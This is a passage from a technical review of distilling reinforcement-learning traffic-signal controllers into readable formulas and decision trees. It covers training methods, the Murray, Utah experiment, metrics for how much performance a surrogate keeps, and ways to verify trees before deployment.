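| DRSQ targets | 0.73 and 0.27 | 1.00 and 0.00 |
| DRHQ targets | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Push under DRSQ | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Push under DRHQ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| VIPER's weight | 1 | 40 |

The "push" is the target share minus G's current share for the teacher's action, when G scores both actions equally. It equals the slope of the loss, so it measures how strongly one record affects that action's score. DRHQ gives the same push in both states, although a mistake in B is forty times as bad. DRSQ gives about twice the push in B, but it still barely distinguishes serious mistakes from very serious ones, because a gap of 5 already gives targets of 0.993 and 0.007.

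DRSQ's targets also depend on the units of the reward. If the designer measured waiting in minutes instead of seconds, all Q-values would shrink by a factor of 60. The targets would become 0.504 and 0.496 in state A and 0.66 and 0.34 in state B, so G would learn almost no preference in A and only a mild preference for switching in B. DRHQ gives the same targets in any unit.

G can never quite reach its all-or-nothing targets. A lead of one point gives the top action a share of 0.73, and a lead of five points gives it 0.993, so training keeps widening the leads after the ranking is right. The points in a table of contributions therefore have no fixed scale, and an engineer should not compare scores from one month's version of the formula with those from the next.

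### The states that G copies

The states in the replay memory result from G's own decisions, apart from occasional random actions. As in DAgger, G should therefore get examples of the queues that its own mistakes create. DAgger keeps every state it collects, whereas the replay memory discards the oldest. States from the first days, when G performed poorly, soon disappear, which removes some irrelevant examples. But once G keeps queues short, the examples of long queues disappear too, and the formula may slowly lose the ability to clear a long queue after a crash or a detector fault.

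The program draws states from the memory uniformly, without VIPER's weights for critical states. Suppose that G cannot distinguish A from B, perhaps because no variable measures the turning lane's length, and must therefore give "keep" the same share in both. With 70 visits to A and 10 to B, DRHQ's loss is smallest when that share is 70/80, or 88 percent, and DRSQ's when it is 64 percent. With either loss, G keeps the main road green and the turning lane overflows. If records were weighted as in VIPER, DRHQ's best share for "keep" would be 70/470, or 15 percent, and G would switch.

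The change would take one extra multiplication per record, since the network already computes the Q-values. Ault and colleagues do not report trying it. It might do harm early in training, because the gaps between an untrained network's Q-values are meaningless.

### State Street and 4500 South

The test intersection is where two major roads, State Street and East 4500 South, cross in Murray, Utah, a suburb of Salt Lake City. It typically handles more than 50,000 vehicles a day. Ault and colleagues modelled it in SUMO and took the clearance intervals from the Utah Department of Transportation's database.

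They chose three days in 2019 with different amounts of traffic and simulated each from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m.

| Demand | Date | Vehicles | Vehicles per second, peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Monday, 6 May | 45,112 | 1.29 |
| Medium | Wednesday, 1 May | 51,298 | 1.42 |
| High | Friday, 21 June | 61,261 | 1.59 |

Even the quietest day has almost five times as many vehicles per hour as Zhu and colleagues' intersection. The paper's average rates of 1.04, 1.19 and 1.42 vehicles per second don't quite match its totals, which would each take 12 hours to arrive at those rates, not 14. Either the simulated day was shorter than the text states or the averages are too high. This should not affect the comparison between controllers, since each was tested on the same traffic.

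Ault and colleagues ran each experiment 30 times with different random seeds and plotted 95 percent confidence intervals, so their results are much less likely to be due to chance than those of Zhu and colleagues. However, the delay curves come from training episodes that all replay the same recorded day, with new random arrival times inside each five-minute interval. The results therefore show how well a policy can adapt to one day's traffic pattern, but not how a policy trained on the Monday would handle the Friday.

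The baseline is SUMO's actuated controller. It serves the phases in a fixed order, protected left turns before through traffic, with a maximum green of 300 seconds, compared with 40 to 60 seconds in FHWA's example for a major road. If traffic on one road leaves no gaps, the simulated controller can keep everyone else waiting for up to five minutes, which may make it easier to beat. But long greens also reduce the time spent on yellow and red, so the setting may have helped the baseline at high demand. A run with a lower maximum would have shown whether the setting helped or hurt.

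The three-second minimum phase length also differs from practice. It is acceptable for a left turn, but FHWA's typical minimum for through traffic on such a road is at least 7 seconds, and pedestrians need much longer to cross. A controller that gains by switching quickly would lose part of its advantage under these longer minimums. The experiment also omits max-pressure, a rule with no parameters to train, so it cannot show whether training 352 parameters achieves more than that rule does.

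### What the formula can do: tuning with CMA-ES

Before testing DRSQ and DRHQ, Ault and colleagues asked whether any setting of Equation 1's parameters could control the intersection well. They searched for one with the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which needs neither a teacher nor Q-values. CMA-ES draws candidate sets of parameters at random around a current average, simulates whole days with each, and moves the average towards the candidates with the least delay. It also adjusts the spread of the next draws so that they range further in directions that have reduced delay.

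On all three days, the tuned formula's delay was competitive with that of a DQN that controlled the signal directly, so a readable formula can do about as well as a neural network at this intersection. The search tried extreme parameter values, and the paper states no limits on weights or exponents, so an agency would have to check that the chosen parameters still satisfy the monotonicity condition in Definition 1.

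Readability alone did not ensure a good result. Ault and colleagues also tried two simpler functions that are common in reinforcement learning, a polynomial basis, which adds up weighted products of the state variables, and a Fourier basis, which adds up weighted cosines. After more than 100 epochs, the polynomial had improved somewhat and the Fourier basis had not, and neither had found a policy that cleared all vehicles by the end of the simulated day. Ault and colleagues call both functions regulatable, but this is doubtful for the Fourier basis, because a cosine that runs through more than half a cycle both rises and falls. They did not test which part of Equation 1 explains its better result. It may be the clearance factor, since a controller that ignores the time lost in switching wastes much of its green time.

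CMA-ES needed a very long search to reach its good result. Each update of the average took 24 simulated days. At medium demand, the formula remained worse than actuated control for at least 25 updates, or 600 days, and its performance took nearly 4,000 more days to stabilize. The total was about 4,600 days, or more than twelve years, of simulated traffic. Some candidates could not clear the traffic at all.

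No agency could put drivers through that, and Ault and colleagues rule out CMA-ES for tuning on the street. The objection is much weaker in a simulator, where a terrible candidate harms nobody. The 24 days of an update can also run in parallel, so the whole search takes about as long as 192 days run one after another. An agency that intends to train in simulation and then install a fixed formula could use CMA-ES without a teacher. It could also minimise delay directly, because a simulator records each vehicle's delay when the vehicle leaves. DRHQ has to learn from waiting time instead, which a controller can observe while running.

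### What training on the job finds

DRSQ and DRHQ learn much faster, which matters if training takes place in real traffic. PPO, which Ault and colleagues also tested, learns much faster too. Here PPO uses G's scores to set the probability of each action and raises the probability of actions that turn out better than a neural network predicted. It limits how much each update can change the policy, so performance should not suddenly deteriorate.

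| Method | Days until better than actuated control, low and medium demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|
| DRSQ and DRHQ | 1 | 20 |
| PPO | about 15 | never |
| CMA-ES | at least 600 (medium) | similar |

The single day for DRSQ and DRHQ is impressive, but learning may not fully explain it. A neural network's initial choices are random, whereas Equation 1 with every parameter at 1 adds up vehicles, waiting times and speeds, so from the start it tends to select the combination whose drivers have waited longest. That is already a sensible rule, except that it has no penalty for switching. A run with all parameters fixed at 1 would have shown how much the training added. The controller apparently did not perform well on the first day, though. According to Texas A&M's account of the study, *Optimizing Traffic Signals To Reduce Intersection Wait Times* (2021), it took about two days to learn which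 actions relieved congestion.

The 20 days at high demand may be due more to the random actions than to how fast G learns. Both variants overtook actuated control only when the random actions stopped, which happened after exactly 20 days. If the controller decides every three seconds, a 5 percent chance of a random action means an average of one a minute. Each can force two signal changes, away from the right combination and back, and each change takes several seconds of yellow and red. Light traffic leaves enough spare green time to absorb this, but 95 vehicles arriving per minute leave hardly any, so the formula may have been good enough long before the delay curve showed it. Ault and colleagues point to an earlier proposal to train a controller in light traffic before exposing it to heavy traffic, which they expect to help readable functions in particular.

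DRHQ had slightly less delay than DRSQ at low demand, a statistically significant difference, and about the same delay at medium and high demand. This would be expected if Q-value gaps grow with traffic. In heavy traffic, most gaps would be large enough for softmax to produce targets close to 1 and 0, making the two variants almost the same method. In light traffic, DRSQ uses some of G's limited flexibility to reproduce small gaps that don't affect the choice. The recommendation of DRHQ over DRSQ thus rests on a small advantage on one day out of three, though DRHQ also has the advantage of not depending on the units of the reward.

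The separately trained DQN had less delay than either variant on every day. The formula tuned with CMA-ES was competitive with the DQN, so most of the gap probably comes from the training rather than the formula. The cause could be that the labels came from a network that was still learning, that trivial and critical states were treated equally, or that the reward was based on waiting time. Fitting G to the finished DQN would have tested the first explanation, but the paper reports no such experiment.

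The 19.4 percent reduction is DRHQ's best result, and the paper plots the delays for each day without listing the values. Other work suggests that a gain of that size is plausible. Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control*, report 4.9 to 19.9 percent less delay than actuated control, depending on the time of day, in a calibrated simulation of a corridor in Coral Gables, Florida. Their controllers were neural networks and their corridor had several intersections, so their results are only a rough check on DRHQ's.

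### PPO with more time

Ault and colleagues conclude that policy-gradient methods such as PPO are unsuitable for training a readable function for traffic signal control, because they learn slowly and settle on inferior policies. Two later studies from the same laboratory support the claim that these methods learn slowly, but cast some doubt on the claim that they settle on inferior policies.

Ault and Sharon, in *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (2021), trained neural networks with PPO and DQN on simulated traffic from the German cities of Cologne and Ingolstadt. In their validation tests, PPO needed about 1,400 episodes to converge and the DQN about 100. PPO's best episode beat the DQN's in four of six tasks, but PPO was unstable, and the DQN was ahead in five of the six over the last ten episodes of training. PPO's best average delay was 19.9 seconds at the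 single Ingolstadt intersection, against 21.5 for the DQN, but 55.1 seconds at the single Cologne intersection, against 26.1. In *Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Applied to Multi-intersection Traffic Signal Control* (2022), Ault and Sharon put PPO's average advantage in these benchmarks at about 5 percent.

PPO is slow even with a neural network, so the readable formula is not the only cause. CMA-ES needed about a hundred times as many samples as the methods in the Utah plots, which suggests that PPO had only tens of days to train G. With a thousand or more days in a simulator, PPO might find a better formula than it did in Utah, but nobody seems to have tried this.

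### Follow-up work without the readable formula

There seems to be no independent replication of the Utah experiment, although Ault and colleagues published their code, which runs on SUMO 1.0.1. Their later work continued with the neural network. In 2021, Ault and Sharon introduced RESCO (Reinforced Signal Control), a toolkit for comparing learned signal controllers, which includes the 2020 Q-network but no readable formula. They credit that network with the 19.4 percent improvement over actuated control, but the 2020 abstract attributes this figure to DRHQ, the readable formula. The network did better than DRHQ on all three days, so its own best figure should be higher.

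*The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies six of the toolkit's controllers, including the DQN, to signalised intersections in Salt Lake City, and *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) uses the toolkit to train controllers on traffic disrupted by incidents. Other work makes controllers readable in different ways. *π-Light* (2024), for example, represents the policy as a short program that can run on cheap roadside hardware. None of this work tests whether a monotone formula trained with DRHQ works at a second intersection.

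RESCO also lacks an actuated controller among its baselines. In the 2021 version, these are fixed-time control, max-pressure and a "greedy" rule. The greedy rule gives green to the combination with the most queued and approaching vehicles, so it amounts to a monotone formula with equal weights. On one artificial grid of 16 intersections, Ault and Sharon found that the best learned method had 20 percent less delay than the greedy rule and 44 percent less than the DQN, so the untrained greedy rule had about 30 percent less delay than the DQN. The grid is a special case because its intersections affect each other, but the result is a good reason to compare any prospective teacher with a simple rule before copying it.

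Sharon told Texas A&M that, as a next step, Ault and colleagues wanted to give the readable formula a head start by letting it observe the installed controller, while guaranteeing a minimum level of performance. G could learn to imitate the actuated controller before taking over the signal, which would spare drivers poor control in the first days. No published test of the idea seems to have followed.

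The three separate days in Murray were also too few to train G on some weeks and measure its delay on others, including holidays and days with unusual traffic. A researcher could now do this more easily with version 2 of the toolkit, which simulates a full year of recorded traffic in Salt Lake City, according to Pi-Star-Lab's *Reinforcement Signal Control (RESCO) Benchmark*.

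## Measuring what is lost between teacher and surrogate

Before a surrogate replaces the installed controller, an agency needs to know how much of the teacher's advantage the surrogate keeps. How often the two agree is not enough to measure this. The deeper of Zhu and colleagues' CART trees chose the same action as its network in 84 percent of states and earned slightly more reward, while the small tree they printed never gave one of the movements a green light. To measure the loss, an engineer must have the surrogate control the signal in simulation and compare its performance with that of both the teacher and the installed controller.

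### A test in six steps

The simulator should use the intersection's real yellow, red clearance and minimum green times.

1. Fix both policies, and switch off any random exploratory actions by the teacher.
2. Set aside whole days of traffic that played no part in training the teacher, fitting the surrogate or choosing among candidate surrogates.
3. Let the teacher run the signal on those days. In every state, record its action and the action the surrogate would have taken.
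4. Let the surrogate run the signal in the same traffic. In every state it reaches, record the teacher's preferred action and Q-values as well.
5. Run the installed controller, usually an actuated one, and a simple rule such as max-pressure in the same traffic.
6. Compare the average delays, then the waits and greens of each movement. Repeat the runs with heavier demand and with faulty detectors.

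Step 2 excludes the traffic used to choose a surrogate because the chosen surrogate tends to look better on that traffic than it is. VIPER, for example, returns the best of all the trees it has grown. Suppose it compares 80 equally good trees, and each tree's average delay has a random error of 0.6 seconds. The tree with the lowest measured delay will look about 1.5 seconds better than it is.

### From agreement to delay

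Agreement on teacher states is the share of step 3 states in which both policies choose the same action. Agreement on the surrogate's own states is the same measure for the states in step 4. If the second figure is much lower, the surrogate's mistakes are leading it into traffic that its training data did not cover. More data from its own runs, as in DAgger, should help.

The Q-value loss per decision accounts for how bad each disagreement is. It is the average, over the states in step 4, of the Q-value of the teacher's action minus that of the surrogate's. If the reward is minus the number of waiting vehicles and there is no discounting, an engineer can convert this loss into seconds. By Little's law, the average number of vehicles waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait. At 1,200 vehicles an hour, or one every three seconds, a loss of 0.67 vehicles per decision therefore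 corresponds to 2 seconds of extra delay per vehicle.

The performance gap directly measures the delay the surrogate adds: its average delay minus the teacher's. If the gap is much larger than the Q-value loss predicts, either the Q-values are wrong or the discount factor gives too little weight to harm that comes late.

A PPO teacher provides no Q-values, but an engineer can use a simulator to estimate the reward lost when the surrogate chooses a different action from the teacher. The engineer saves the simulation state where the two disagree, starts one copy with each action, and lets the teacher control both copies afterward. The difference in total reward, averaged over several random continuations, estimates the loss from that one decision.

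The table gives invented results for two trees copied from the same teacher. The average delay is 28 seconds under the teacher and 40 seconds under actuated control.

| Measure | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on teacher states | 95% | 84% |
| Agreement on own states | 78% | 82% |
| Q-value loss per decision (vehicles) | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| Average delay | 37 s | 30 s |
| Performance gap | 9 s | 2 s |
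| Share of benefit kept | 25% | 83% |

Tree A looks better until it has to run the signal. The last row compares each tree with what the agency already has:

share kept = (actuated delay − surrogate delay) / (actuated delay − teacher delay).

For tree B, this share is (40 − 30) / (40 − 28) = 10/12, or 83 percent. It is negative if the surrogate is worse than actuated control and above 100 percent if the surrogate is better than the teacher. The share also depends on the baseline. If max-pressure achieves 31 seconds at the same intersection, tree B keeps (31 − 30) / (31 − 28), or a third, of the teacher's advantage over max-pressure.

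*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026), a method for copying controllers with continuous actions, divides the surrogate's total reward by the teacher's instead. That ratio is simple, but it leaves out the installed controller. Tree B has only 7 percent more delay than its teacher, but it loses 17 percent of the teacher's improvement over the installed controller.

### How many runs a comparison needs

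A random seed fixes when each simulated vehicle arrives. The engineer should test every controller on the same seeds, so that a burst of traffic affects all of them, and compare delays seed by seed. Suppose the standard deviation across seeds is 4 seconds for each controller's average delay, but only 2 seconds for the difference between surrogate and teacher on the same seed. The 95 percent confidence interval for the performance gap then extends about 2 × t / √n seconds either side of the average difference, where n is the number of seeds and t is a multiplier from standard tables, 2.26 for ten seeds and 2.05 for thirty.

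| Paired seeds | Interval for a gap of 2 s | Share of the 12 s benefit kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 to 3.4 s | 71% to 95% |
| 30 | 1.3 to 2.7 s | 77% to 90% |
| 100 | 1.6 to 2.4 s | 80% to 87% |

Without pairing, each controller would need about 220 runs to match the precision of thirty paired seeds. Thirty paired seeds for each level of demand is a sensible start, and an agency should add more if the interval still contains both acceptable and unacceptable losses.

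The last column treats the 12-second benefit as exact, although it comes from the same simulations. Bootstrapping removes this simplification. A program draws thirty seeds at random, with replacement, from the thirty available, keeps the three controllers' delays for each seed together, and recalculates the share from the new averages. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95 percent of the resulting shares form the interval.

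Varying the traffic seed is enough to judge one particular tree. Showing that a method produces good trees also requires repeating the training, because another teacher or another sample of states gives a different tree. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues trained three teachers for each task, fitted three surrogates to each teacher, and tested every model in 1,000 episodes. This is more careful than most work on surrogates, but the nine surrogates are not independent results, because those fitted to the same teacher share its faults. Three teachers also leave a lot of uncertainty. A 95 percent confidence interval based on three values extends 2.5 standard deviations either side of their average, compared with 0.7 for ten.

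### What an average delay hides

Tree B's gap of 2 seconds could mean that every driver waits 2 seconds longer, or that ten drivers in a thousand, all in the same left-turn lane, wait 200 seconds longer. The engineer should therefore record the longest wait and the number of greens separately for each movement. A movement with arrivals and no greens is enough reason to reject a surrogate, even if its average delay is low.

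A movement that never gets a green can even improve the average if the simulation counts only finished trips, because its drivers never finish. Xiong, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Optimization and Interpretability of Intelligent–Traditional Signal Control Based on Spatiotemporal Pressure Perception*, avoid this by counting every unfinished vehicle as exiting when the simulation ends. This still understates the wait, since the vehicle would have stood there longer.

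Test traffic should include conditions absent from the training traffic, such as a holiday, 20 percent more vehicles or a blocked lane. If the tree assigns a queue of thirty vehicles to a leaf fitted to queues of six to twelve, we can judge whether that leaf's action suits the longer queue only by measuring the resulting delay.

Detector faults need separate runs. For each detector, the engineer fixes the reading at "occupied", the usual fault, and then at "empty", and records the longest wait on every movement. A tree whose only test is whether more than five vehicles are waiting responds to a stuck detector the same way however long the fault lasts. A monotone formula that adds up waiting time may respond more strongly as the fault continues, because the wait of the falsely detected vehicle keeps growing. That vehicle's phase could eventually stay green indefinitely unless the surrounding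 logic enforces a maximum green time.

### High agreement with low reward, and the reverse

Recent work on other control tasks shows how much agreement and performance can differ. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) built surrogates for networks that play two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man with nine actions and Road Runner with eighteen. They reduced each screen image to 16 numbers and calculated how much each number contributed to the network's choice of action. They then grouped the states by these contributions, with one group per action, and picked one state near the boundary between each pair of groups, which gave 36 states for Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for Road Runner. They labelled these states with the network's actions and fitted decision trees and linear and logistic regressions to them.

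In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs for each action, converted into probabilities) agreed with its PPO teacher in 82.9 percent of states but scored poorly. In Road Runner, a tree agreed with its DQN teacher in only 54.7 percent of states but scored slightly more than the teacher. These results show that agreement cannot be used to rank surrogates across tasks. They do not show that lower agreement helps, because the games, teachers and types of surrogate all differ. The selection of states may contribute to the mismatch between agreement and score, because boundary states show where the teacher's choice changes but not how much a mistake there would lower the score.

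A follow-up, *ReShap*, allows a fairer comparison. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted surrogates to all the states that the teacher visited, and added LunarLander, a simulated landing with four engine commands. For the same DQN teacher, a tree agreed in 78.0 percent of states and earned 45.6 percent of the teacher's reward, while a logistic regression agreed in 73.0 percent and earned 198.4 percent. Because the logistic regression earned nearly twice the teacher's reward, the teacher was probably weak. If so, some disagreements were corrections. Qian and colleagues conclude that reward should be the main measure and agreement a secondary diagnostic.

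In their Atari results, the teachers trained with A2C (advantage actor-critic, another policy-gradient method) took a single action throughout the recorded games, so every surrogate copied them perfectly and the agreement scores were uninformative. A signal controller that keeps the main road green all night is almost as easy to copy. Reports of agreement should therefore include the share of states in which the teacher takes its most common action, since a surrogate that always took that action would agree that often.

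The most detailed closed-loop comparison comes from power grid control. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a PPO network to relieve overloaded lines on a small simulated grid by choosing among 219 switching actions. They recorded its actions only in states where at least one line carried more than 85 percent of its limit. To these records they fitted a decision tree with at most 100 leaves and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 larger trees. They ran all controllers on 100 episodes held out from training, each lasting up to three simulated weeks.

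| Controller | Agreement with teacher | Mean reward | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | 1,821 | 3 |
| PPO teacher | – | 4,530 | 37 |
| Tree, 100 leaves | 78.3% | 5,584 | 59 |
| Forest, 190,628 nodes | 63.3% | 5,581 | 59 |

The tree's improvement over taking no action is 139 percent of the teacher's. Based on the standard deviations that Dmitruka and Freivalds report, the 95 percent interval for the tree's lead in reward is about 1,054 ± 660, even without accounting for the pairing of episodes. Chance variation between episodes is therefore unlikely to explain the lead. The forest did equally well although its agreement with the teacher was 15 points lower than the tree's, so the additional disagreements had almost no effect on performance.

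Dmitruka and Freivalds offer several reasons why the surrogates outperformed the teacher. The teacher had not finished learning and still chose partly at random, whereas the tree always takes the same action in the same state. The data also left out calm periods when the choice hardly mattered. A run in which the teacher always took its most probable action would have shown how much of the gain came from removing the randomness. A traffic engineer should include that run whenever the teacher is a PPO network, because otherwise the surrogate may get credit for an improvement that changing one setting in the teacher would also produce.

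The average also masked a risky episode in which the tree lasted the full three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 120 percent of its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, so this one barely affected the reward.

### What rapid switching costs a signal

A surrogate can complete its task every time and still operate the equipment badly. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) copied a network that balances a pole on a moving cart into a regression tree seven levels deep. The teacher network, trained with TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), outputs a continuous force, while the surrogate tree can output only a limited set of forces. They added random noise to the teacher's actions while collecting data to show the tree how to recover from mistakes.

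The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, although that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. It balanced the pole by rapidly reversing the force, whereas the network had made small, smooth corrections. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that this switching could wear out real machinery, but they don't report how often it happened. One of their other figures must be wrong, since they describe a swing of about 0.5 radians either way as safely inside a limit of 0.209 radians.

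The reward in that task was one point for every step with the pole upright, so reversing the force carried no penalty. At an intersection, every signal change loses green time, 5.2 seconds in the earlier FHWA example. A signal that changes every 30 seconds loses 120 × 5.2 = 624 seconds an hour, or 17 percent of the time. If a surrogate changes the signal every 15 seconds, the loss doubles to 1,248 seconds, or 35 percent.

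Suppose two phase combinations share the remaining green equally, and a lane discharges 1,800 vehicles per hour of green. Each lane then serves 744 vehicles an hour under the slower rhythm and 588 under the faster one. If 650 vehicles an hour arrive in each lane, the slower rhythm keeps up, but under the faster one every queue grows by 62 vehicles an hour. Both would keep up in light traffic, so a test at night might not reveal the problem.

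Such changes barely lower agreement. If the surrogate makes one stray switch and returns at the next decision, the signal changes twice and loses 10.4 seconds. With a decision every five seconds, twenty stray switches an hour still leave agreement at 97 percent but waste almost three and a half minutes.

Trees are prone to rapid switching because their actions change abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a tree gives the side road green whenever at least five vehicles wait there, regardless of which road already has green. When the fifth vehicle arrives, the signal changes. One vehicle leaves, and the tree returns the green to the main road with four still waiting. A minimum green time limits the damage, but the engineer has to include it in the simulation, because a surrogate fitted without it will behave differently once the minimum overrides some of its choices.

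### A signal controller copied but not replaced

The most recent traffic example among these studies is by Xiong and colleagues, whose published tests of the copy measure only its agreement with the teacher. The teacher, a PPO network, controls the middle of five simulated intersections, and max-pressure control runs the other four. Every five seconds the network chooses one of four phase combinations, and each change requires three seconds of yellow. Its input is a table of 24 lanes with eight numbers each, including queues, vehicles about to join them and the current signal display.

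They copied the network in two stages, using 3,000 decisions recorded over ten runs of 1,500 seconds. They condensed the input to 22 features, such as the queue for each combination and the difference in pressure from each neighbour. They first trained XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small trees, to predict the network's action from these features. They then trained a single decision tree on a mixture of the network's actions and XGBoost's probabilities, with a weight of 40 percent on the probabilities.

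The best tree, six levels deep, agreed with the network in 71.2 percent of cases. A tree fitted without XGBoost's probabilities reached about 60 percent. The main text does not report how often XGBoost agreed with the network, although Xiong and colleagues describe the tree as comparably accurate.

They also write that the tree preserves the network's performance, but they report no run in which the tree or the XGBoost model controlled the signal. Average travel time was 140.2 seconds with the teacher, 147.1 when max-pressure controlled the middle intersection too, and 405.9 under fixed-time control. If the tree averaged 147.1 seconds, it would keep 97 percent of the teacher's improvement over fixed-time control but none of its improvement over max-pressure. The tree differs from the teacher in 29 percent of its choices, so it could easily lose that 6.9-second advantage.

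The condensed features are a concern because they leave out the current signal display, so the tree has no input showing whether its choice requires a change. The network's input included the display, so it could hold a green to avoid the yellow. Counting signal changes in a closed-loop run would show whether the omission matters, and the simulator was already available.

### Where the loss comes from

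Axis-aligned splits test one variable at a time, so they lose accuracy along slanted boundaries such as "serve the longer queue", which they can only approximate in steps. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues let each split test a weighted sum of variables, so it can follow a slanted boundary. Over nine control tasks, their surrogates generally kept at least as much of the teacher's reward as ordinary trees, which sometimes kept less than 75 percent. Part of the difference may come from the leaves of their surrogates, which contain linear formulas instead of fixed actions.

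A slanted question with ten weights is harder to read, so it is often better to give an ordinary tree one input that combines the relevant quantities. Al-Tamari and Kadour added the pole's angle to a multiple of its angular speed, which let their tree test both at once. For a signal, the corresponding input is the difference between two competing queues. Asking whether the eastbound queue exceeds the northbound one by three vehicles can replace a whole series of questions about the individual queues.

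A tree of limited depth has to merge situations that the teacher distinguishes. In Xiong and colleagues' search, the best depth was also the deepest they tried, so a deeper tree might have agreed with the teacher more often. The placement of the questions also matters. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control Through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025) compared trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 questions, all copied from a DQN that runs a heat pump. Some trees had every level filled. Others were grown by always splitting the leaf whose predictions differed most from the teacher's, so their branches varied in length. With enough questions, these uneven trees came closer than the full ones to the teacher's reward on 14 test days. An agency should therefore limit the number of leaves instead of the depth, because a quiet intersection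 may need one question and a congested one six.

Their trees are converted after training, which can itself reduce performance. During training, each question combines several weighted variables and sends a state partly down both branches. After conversion, each question uses only its most heavily weighted variable, with a sharp threshold. The test has to use the converted tree because an engineer would read and install that version.

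Rare phases disappear from the tree when no leaf contains enough examples of them. Xiong and colleagues' best tree required at least 100 examples in every leaf. With four actions and ordinary labels, a phase combination that the teacher chose fewer than 25 times could never be the most common action in such a leaf, however urgent each of those choices was. Longer recordings and weights for critical states help. Recording only busy periods, as Dmitruka and Freivalds did, may also help, but it might exclude a side street that has traffic only at night.

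Labels can also be noisy. Dmitruka and Freivalds stored three actions for each state, drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher prefers one of two actions with a probability of 70 percent, the other action is drawn at least twice in 22 percent of such states. Dmitruka and Freivalds suspect that these contradictory labels explain why the forest agreed with the teacher less often than the single tree did. A program can avoid the noise by storing the teacher's most probable action once, or by storing the probabilities, which also show when the choice was close.

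Near-ties between actions lower agreement with the teacher but don't necessarily add delay. In one leaf of Xiong and colleagues' tree, the probabilities are 57 percent for east–west straight traffic and 43 percent for north–south. If these match how often the teacher makes each choice, a tree that always takes the first option disagrees with the teacher in 43 percent of that leaf's states. But the leaf applies only when the average queue is below 0.04, so if that figure is in vehicles, the intersection is almost empty and the choice probably matters little. An engineer can separate such cases from real faults by sorting all disagreements by Q-value loss and replaying the worst hundred in the simulator. If most of them involve the same turning lane or missing input, the surrogate needs a better feature or more examples of that situation. Adding depth elsewhere would only make the tree harder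 to read.

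## Reading, verifying and editing the surrogate before use

Simulation tests cover only the traffic that occurs in them. A tree defines an action for every possible state, so an engineer can also examine it directly, either by reading it or with software that searches for faults. Bastani and colleagues, for example, used a solver to find a losing position for a tree that had played 50 perfect test games.

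### What an auditor can read off a tree

Suppose a tree decides every five seconds whether a main road or a side road gets green. It has two splits and three leaves:

1. With four or fewer vehicles on the side road, the main road gets green.
2. With five or more on the side road and six or fewer on the main road, the side road gets green.
3. With five or more on the side road and seven or more on the main road, the main road gets green.

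If a driver complains about a red light on the side road, the auditor can look up the recorded state and follow it down the tree. With eight vehicles on the side road and nine on the main road, rule 3 applied. The auditor can also tell the driver that three fewer vehicles on the main road would have changed the decision.

Listing every condition that leads to a phase often reveals more. Here the side road gets green only under rule 2, so four drivers could wait there all night while the main road is empty. A simulation of busy hours might never produce this case.

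The auditor can also fix one input and see which rules can still apply. If the side-road detector fails and always reads zero, only rule 1 applies and the side road never gets green. If it always reads ten, the side road gets green whenever the main road has six or fewer vehicles, even if no one is waiting on the side road.

Two rules in a tree cannot contradict each other, because every state reaches exactly one leaf. But a tree can contain a reversal, in which a lane loses the green light because its queue is longer. A program can find reversals by comparing neighbouring leaves. It can also find branches whose conditions cannot all hold, such as "at most four vehicles" followed by "at least eight". CART does not create such branches, since it needs training states on both sides of a split, but a person who edits the tree might. The program can find a branch that requires an empty lane with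 a positive waiting time only if someone specifies how the two variables are related.

### What the tree itself has to guarantee

Fixed logic enforces some safety rules regardless of the tree's output, so an engineer can check that logic once and keep it when the tree changes.

| Rule | Where to enforce it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| No conflicting greens | List of permitted combinations | Inspect the list |
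| Yellow, red clearance and minimum green | Signal logic | Test the logic with every possible change |
| Every movement can get green | Tree | List the leaves for each movement |
| A small counting error does not change the signal | Tree | Measure the distance to other leaves |
| No driver waits longer than a set limit | Tree or signal logic | Analyse either one together with a model of traffic |

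The outer logic can change the tree's decisions, for example by holding a green that the tree would have ended. A check of waiting times therefore has to include both.

### How wrong a count can be before the signal changes

Bastani and colleagues call a policy ε-robust at a state if it takes the same action in every state where no variable differs by more than ε. For a tree, a program can calculate the largest such ε. For each leaf with a different action, it solves a linear program, which means finding the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints:

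minimise ε, subject to |s[i] − s₀[i]| ≤ ε for every variable i, and s satisfying every condition on the path to that leaf.

Here s₀ is the observed state, and the smallest ε over all these leaves is the answer. (The paper prints "max" instead of "min", which would let ε grow without limit, and it omits a minus sign from the thresholds on right-hand branches.)

If each split tests a single variable, an engineer can do the calculation by hand. For each leaf, the engineer works out how far each variable would have to move to reach it and takes the largest of these distances. These are the results for three states of the invented tree, whose exact thresholds are 4.5 and 6.5.

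| Side road | Main road | Green for | Distance to a leaf with the other action | Miscount tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | Side | 2.5 (rule 1) | 2 vehicles |
| 3 | 9 | Main | 2.5 (rule 2) | 2 vehicles |
| 5 | 3 | Side | 0.5 (rule 1) | None |

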